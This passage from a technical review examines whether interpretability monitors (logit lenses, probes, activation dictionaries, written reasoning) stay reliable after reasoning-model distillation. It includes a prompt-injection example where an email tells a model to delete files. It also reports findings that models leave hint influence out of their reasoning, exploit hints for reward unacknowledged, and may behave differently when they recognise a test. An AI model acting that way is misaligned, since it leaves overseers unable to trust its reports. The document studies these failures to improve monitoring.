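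So the simplest lens could still recover words from the middle layers of a 70B student distilled on R1's traces. Fang and Marks did not run the same test on the Llama model that DeepSeek started from, so we don't know whether distillation made those layers easier or harder to read. They point out that low-rank training on translations of the model's own text may have kept its English representations unusually intact. A code that emerged during reinforcement learning might not map onto English word by word.

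### Reading models that reason without text

Some experimental models do part of their reasoning without writing anything. Coconut, for example, feeds the last layer's hidden state back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token first. CODI does the same but passes the state through a small extra network. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained versions of both from GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, with six of these latent steps per question.

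Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the models needed the latent steps. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without them. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach found much the same in *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026), where a Coconut version of GPT-2 solved 99.0% of the puzzles in one of these sets with latent steps and 96.6% without. Reading the latent steps can hardly explain an answer that doesn't depend on them, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for reasoning only in grade-school arithmetic, where the models needed the steps.

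One problem asks how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe multiplied the latent states by the output layer, the top-ranked tokens included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two subtotals and the answer. To test this on many problems, they worked backward from the final answer, searching the top ten tokens of earlier states for each number in a known correct solution.

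They found a complete solution in 65% to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly, depending on the model. Solutions taken from other problems turned up in only 2% to 8%, even when the search could pick the best of five. For these figures, the search could take any number it needed from the question. When it could not, the rate fell from 93% to 65% for Coconut on GPT-2, and to between 8% and 17% for the other three models. The latent states of those three mostly contain results, and the search has to take the numbers that went into them from the question.

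A second test, by Dilgren and Wiegreffe, needs no known solution. They guessed a calculation from the lens readings, changed one number in the question and checked whether the reading changed as the guess predicted. With three such changes per step, Coconut on GPT-2 passed at least one for every step in 93% of the problems it had answered correctly, and all three for every step in 67%. This shows that the readings follow the problem's logic, but not that the model uses them to get its answer, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim.

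These results carry over poorly to models like the two students. The latent states come from the last layer, where the output layer normally applies, so the test does not show whether a lens can read middle layers. The tested models are also much smaller than the students, with 124 million and about a billion parameters. Their training used correct written steps to guide the latent ones, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe say may be why the latent steps are readable. DeepSeek's students learned to write their steps down, and that training does not reward them for keeping readable intermediate results in their hidden states.

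Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also applied the logit lens to an ordinary trained reasoning model, QwQ-32B, while it solved competition mathematics problems. The entropy of the lens's predictions was high in the early and middle layers and nearly zero in the last layer. High entropy could mean that the model hadn't yet determined which token to output, or that the logit lens reads those layers badly, and entropy alone isn't enough to tell which.

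Their main comparison avoids this problem because it uses the same lens in both conditions. In one, QwQ-32B received its own chosen token as the next input, as usual. In the other, it received a mixture of token embeddings weighted by the tokens' probabilities, which might let it pursue several continuations at once. The entropy profiles were almost identical. This is weaker evidence against parallel reasoning than it looks, because the average mixture was about as uneven as a 96-to-4 split between two tokens, so the model had few real alternatives to keep open.

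## What a harder-to-decompose output layer would mean for monitoring

If distillation caused the low top-token agreement in the two DeepSeek students, it would directly weaken only monitoring that explains a token's score through the features in its output row. Lenses use the original rows, and other common methods don't use the output layer at all. Probes are simple classifiers, usually linear, that use a hidden state to estimate a property such as whether a request is harmful. Activation dictionaries are sparse dictionaries trained on hidden states instead of output rows. People can also read what the model writes before it answers.

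| Method | What it depends on | What would fail if distillation caused the gap | What would still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-level explanation of token scores | Sparse dictionary of the output rows | Features would explain less of each score, and some close calls would come out reversed | The exact score, and tests that remove one feature at a time |
| Logit lens or fitted lens | Original output layer and hidden states | Only the breakdown of its scores into features | Its ranking of tokens |
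| Probe or activation dictionary | Hidden states | Nothing if only the rows changed; possibly a lot if the hidden states changed | Versions fitted to the distilled model itself |
| Reading the written reasoning | Generated text | Nothing | Everything, as far as the text mentions the real influences on the answer |

For probes, the cause of the gap matters more than the gap itself. If distillation lowered agreement by changing the rows, a probe trained on the base model would work as before. If it changed the hidden states instead, it changed the probe's input, though perhaps along directions that don't affect the probe's score.

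### A prompt injection in numbers

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a document that an AI system will process. He and colleagues tested a simple case on Qwen3.5-2B. The prompt sets the trusted task of summarizing an email, quotes an instruction in the email to delete files, and repeats that the trusted task comes first. It ends before naming the next action. The margin of "summarize" over "delete" is −4.00, which makes "delete" about 55 times as likely as "summarize".

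The rebuilt margin is −4.12, so the residual is +0.12, or 3% of the exact value. The three largest deletion features contribute −2.94, −1.70 and −1.61. Three features for summarizing and communicating contribute +0.97, +0.93 and +0.92. These six add up to −3.42, and smaller features supply the other −0.70.

A monitor could have caught the problem from the exact margin, without a dictionary. The features also show that the score comes from the idea of deletion and not from something irrelevant such as spelling. But the margin compares only two chosen words, so it doesn't show that "delete" was the model's most likely next token, or that an agent built on the model would have deleted anything.

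The rebuilt margin has the wrong sign only if the residual has the same sign as the exact margin and is larger in magnitude. In this example, the residual would have to be below −4.00. Errors that large are rare. In the six models without Gemma's limit on logits, the 95th percentile of the absolute error ranges from 1.53 to 3.83 logits, although the largest single errors range from 4.4 to 10.4. Based on the median relative errors, a margin of this size would typically be off by 0.6 to 0.7 logits in the students, compared with 0.3 in Qwen3.5-2B. So even if distillation doubled the error, the rebuilt margin in this example would usually still have the correct sign.

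The features are less reliable for monitoring when the margin is smaller. In a second injection prompt, "delete" leads "ignore" by 2.12, but the features account for only 0.91 of that. The rebuilt score still favors "delete", but the residual makes up 57% of the margin. This prompt also shows a risk of choosing the words by hand. It ends in "should be", and neither word is grammatical there, so the margin may be a poor predictor of what the model would do.

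The first example is also much more accurate than average. He and colleagues rebuilt 480 margins between an appropriate action and a plausible wrong one, pooled over Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 models. The sign was right in 90.6% of them and reversed in about 45. The median adjusted error, which adds 0.5 logits to each denominator, was 28.3%. For a margin of 4.00, that would be about 1.3 logits, ten times the error in the email example. For margins between an answer supported by a source and a plausible alternative, 96.4% of signs were right and the median adjusted error was 17.2%.

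Results were also weak on SecurityEval, a set of prompts for testing whether models write vulnerable code. On 50 margins from Qwen3.5-2B, the rebuilt layer got 88% of the signs right and covered 60% of the margins, compared with 100% on both measures for a set of questions about contracts. None of these action or security results come from the R1 distillates, so explanations of safety-relevant choices are already unreliable in a model whose output layer is comparatively easy to rebuild. Errors twice as large would make the explanations less reliable, but nobody has published the distillates' results on these prompts separately.

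This kind of failure is easy to detect because whoever runs the monitor still has the original output layer and can compute the exact margin and the residual for every decision. The explanation is misleading mainly when someone shows the features without the residual.

### Probes after distillation

The best evidence on probes comes from the same pairs of models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and applied them unchanged to the R1 distillates. The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless requests (killing a person, killing a Python process). OR-Bench, a second set, was used only for testing. The measure is AUC, the probability that the probe scores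 a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its student | Llama-3.1-8B and its student |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on the base model, XSTest | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| Change on the student, XSTest | −0.003 | −0.011 |
| Change on the student, OR-Bench | −0.010 | +0.042 |
| Rotation of the safety direction | 34.9° | 35.1° |

The safety direction runs from the average harmless state to the average harmful one. Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts. A 35° rotation need not damage a linear probe much, because the probe's score depends only on the part of the state that lies along its own direction. If the rotation were the only change, and the two classes formed round clouds of equal size, the probe would keep cos 35°, or 82%, of the separation between them. For the Llama student, that would give an AUC of about 0.89, close to the measured 0.90.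 A probe trained on the student itself has an AUC of 0.93.

These probes mostly used middle layers, so the result is limited evidence about the final state that enters the output layer. The probes also succeeded partly by detecting alarming wording. At the default threshold, the four base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

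AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can stay constant while false alarms increase. Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores, and a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their mean flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the prompts keep their order and AUC doesn't change, but the same threshold now flags 15% of the harmless ones.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured a change of this size. When they moved a probe from Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC fell by only 0.006. None of their updates was a reasoning distillation, but they tested successive training stages of OLMo-2-7B. Supervised fine-tuning multiplied the false-positive rate by 5.9, preference training by 1.05 and the final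 RLVR stage by 1.06. The increase from supervised fine-tuning may be partly due to a change of input format, from raw text to a chat template.

That pattern fits what Tsatsos saw in a preliminary run. Reinforcement learning left hidden states almost unchanged, with cosine similarities to the base model's of at least 0.9998, while distillation lowered the similarities to between 0.79 and 0.96.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found more serious damage. After low-rank fine-tuning of two instruction-tuned models, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the tests, but it fell that much in only about 2% after the weights were compressed to fewer bits. Across all updates, the failure rate was 57% for probes that detect personal information and 8% for probes trained on XSTest. Tsatsos tested the kind of probe that held up best in Duan's experiments, so the good result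 on the students may not extend to other kinds.

Duan repaired all 111 failed cases in a follow-up test by mapping the new model's hidden states back to the old model's, which requires no labels. When Shire and Kim tried such maps, they preserved AUC, but the false-positive rate often remained far from its target. Recomputing the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

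Even a refitted probe shows only what information the hidden state contains, which may differ from what the model uses. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's recall of information from its prompt fell from 59% to 51%, but the accuracy of a probe for that information showed no trend.

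### Activation dictionaries after further training

An activation dictionary has to rebuild the whole hidden state, so more kinds of change can affect it. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that dictionaries trained on base models mostly worked on the chat versions, with Gemma v1 2B as an exception.

Reinforcement learning also seems fairly harmless by this measure. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied one fixed dictionary throughout training, and the share of variance the dictionary failed to reconstruct rose only from 52.1% to 53.9%. However, the overlap between the active features and those of the base model fell to 72%, and features changed most near the output. The largest change in any feature was 0.060 at layer 27, compared with 0.013 at layers 6 and 13. Because the dictionary missed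 about half the variance from the start, it could also miss much of what training adds.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a dictionary trained on Qwen3-1.7B-Base also reconstructed the last layer poorly, capturing only about half the variance of the post-trained model's state just before the final normalization. Without the same measurement on the base model, we can't tell how much of this loss came from post-training. Intervening on the dictionary's features still changed the model's behavior in 30 of 30 cases, so they passed a causal test, as the features in the students' output layers did.

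None of these three studies tested an R1 distillate, and a base model's dictionary could do worse on one. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) concludes that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones. Baek and Tegmark found directions specific to the student, which also suggests that distillation adds features, although their method may overcount them. A base model's dictionary has no direction for a feature that distillation created, so it would fail to reconstruct much of that feature.

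### How much the written reasoning reveals

Reading the model's reasoning avoids these fitting problems, but it helps only if the model writes down what influenced its answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to the hinted option, they check whether it mentions the hint in its reasoning.

Reasoning models do better on this test than ordinary ones. In one experiment in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion. DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence in 59% of the cases where it switched its answer, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model with the same base. R1's rate was lower for other hints, at 34% for a long argument, 25% for a black square beside an option, and 6% for an answer inserted as if the model had already given it.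 It was near zero when the user just asked "Are you sure?"

Chua and Evans suggest that the rewards explain the difference. R1's training mostly rewarded correct final answers, while ordinary chat models learn from reward models that grade the whole response. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a stand-in for such a reward model, it strongly preferred responses that didn't mention the hint's influence.

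The measured rate for R1 varies a lot between studies. A 2025 evaluation by Chen and colleagues put it at 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same six categories of hints on 12 open reasoning models and got 74.8% for R1. Young gives three likely reasons for the gap: more explicit hints, possible updates to the version of R1 available online, and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

| Measurement of DeepSeek-R1 | Rule for counting an acknowledgment | Rate |
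|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Narrower than Young's, by Young's account | 39% |
| Chua and Evans, professor hint only | The text must describe the hint's effect on the answer | 59% |
| Young, main judge | The reasoning must depend on the hint | 74.8% |
| Young, second classifier | A matching phrase is enough; three other models judge the rest | 94.8% |

The last two rows cover the same model's responses, so the choice of classifier alone can shift the rate by 20 points. The 36-point gap between Chen and colleagues and Young therefore doesn't mean that R1 disclosed its reasons more often. Even at 74.8%, a quarter of the influenced answers contain no acknowledgment.

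The kind of hint also matters. Across all 12 models, Young's main judge found acknowledgments in 79% of cases where the hint was presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, but in only 36% where it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. This is somewhat encouraging for monitoring, because rule-breaking is what an overseer most wants to catch. But Young also cites Chen and colleagues, who found that models taught by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

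A monitor should have access to the full reasoning, not just the final answer. By a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but short answers that leave out the reasoning would produce the same numbers.

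Neither Young nor Chua and Evans tested the two distilled students, and R1's rates can't be assumed to apply to them. The students learned to imitate R1's text, and a phrase copied from a teacher may not describe the student's own computation. For example, the Qwen student could lose most of its uses of "wait" with little effect on its accuracy.

### Practical checks for a trained reasoner

Monitoring tools need to be refitted, or at least retested, after each stage of training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probe performance fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. Refitting can take little data. Kissane and colleagues adapted a base-model dictionary to a chat model with 5 million hidden states, and it did about as well as one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. A probe needs at least its threshold recomputed on harmless prompts.

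Any feature-level explanation should come with the exact score, the rebuilt score and the residual. A reasonable rule is to reject the explanation if the residual exceeds half the margin, as it does for "ignore" and "delete". The explanation should also come with a warning if the residual is larger than the leading feature's contribution, because the most important influence could then be missing from the dictionary.

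Running the same prompts through the base model, with its own dictionary, would show whether the residuals grew during distillation. If they grew, the monitor's operator should rely less on feature explanations and more on exact scores, refitted probes and the written reasoning.

The text used to fit a lens can change its readings, so fitted lenses also need to be checked for this effect. He and colleagues propose testing for it in readings of evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in normal use, so a lens that misses this recognition, or shows it when it is absent, could mislead an auditor.

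In the proposed audit, researchers would fit several lenses on text in the same language and about the same task, but vary how often the text discusses oversight. They would apply all the lenses to the same hidden states and compare how much each feature contributes to the same choice between two actions. If features related to testing contribute 1.5 logits with one lens and 0.2 with another, the difference must come from the text used to fit the lenses, because the model's state is the same in both cases.

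A separate experiment would vary the signs of oversight in the prompt and check whether the contributions change with the model's choices. He and colleagues list the audit as future work. On the R1 students, researchers would also need to report the residual for every lens, because with errors of 0.6 logits or more, evaluation awareness could be encoded in a feature that the dictionary missed, and no lens would show it.
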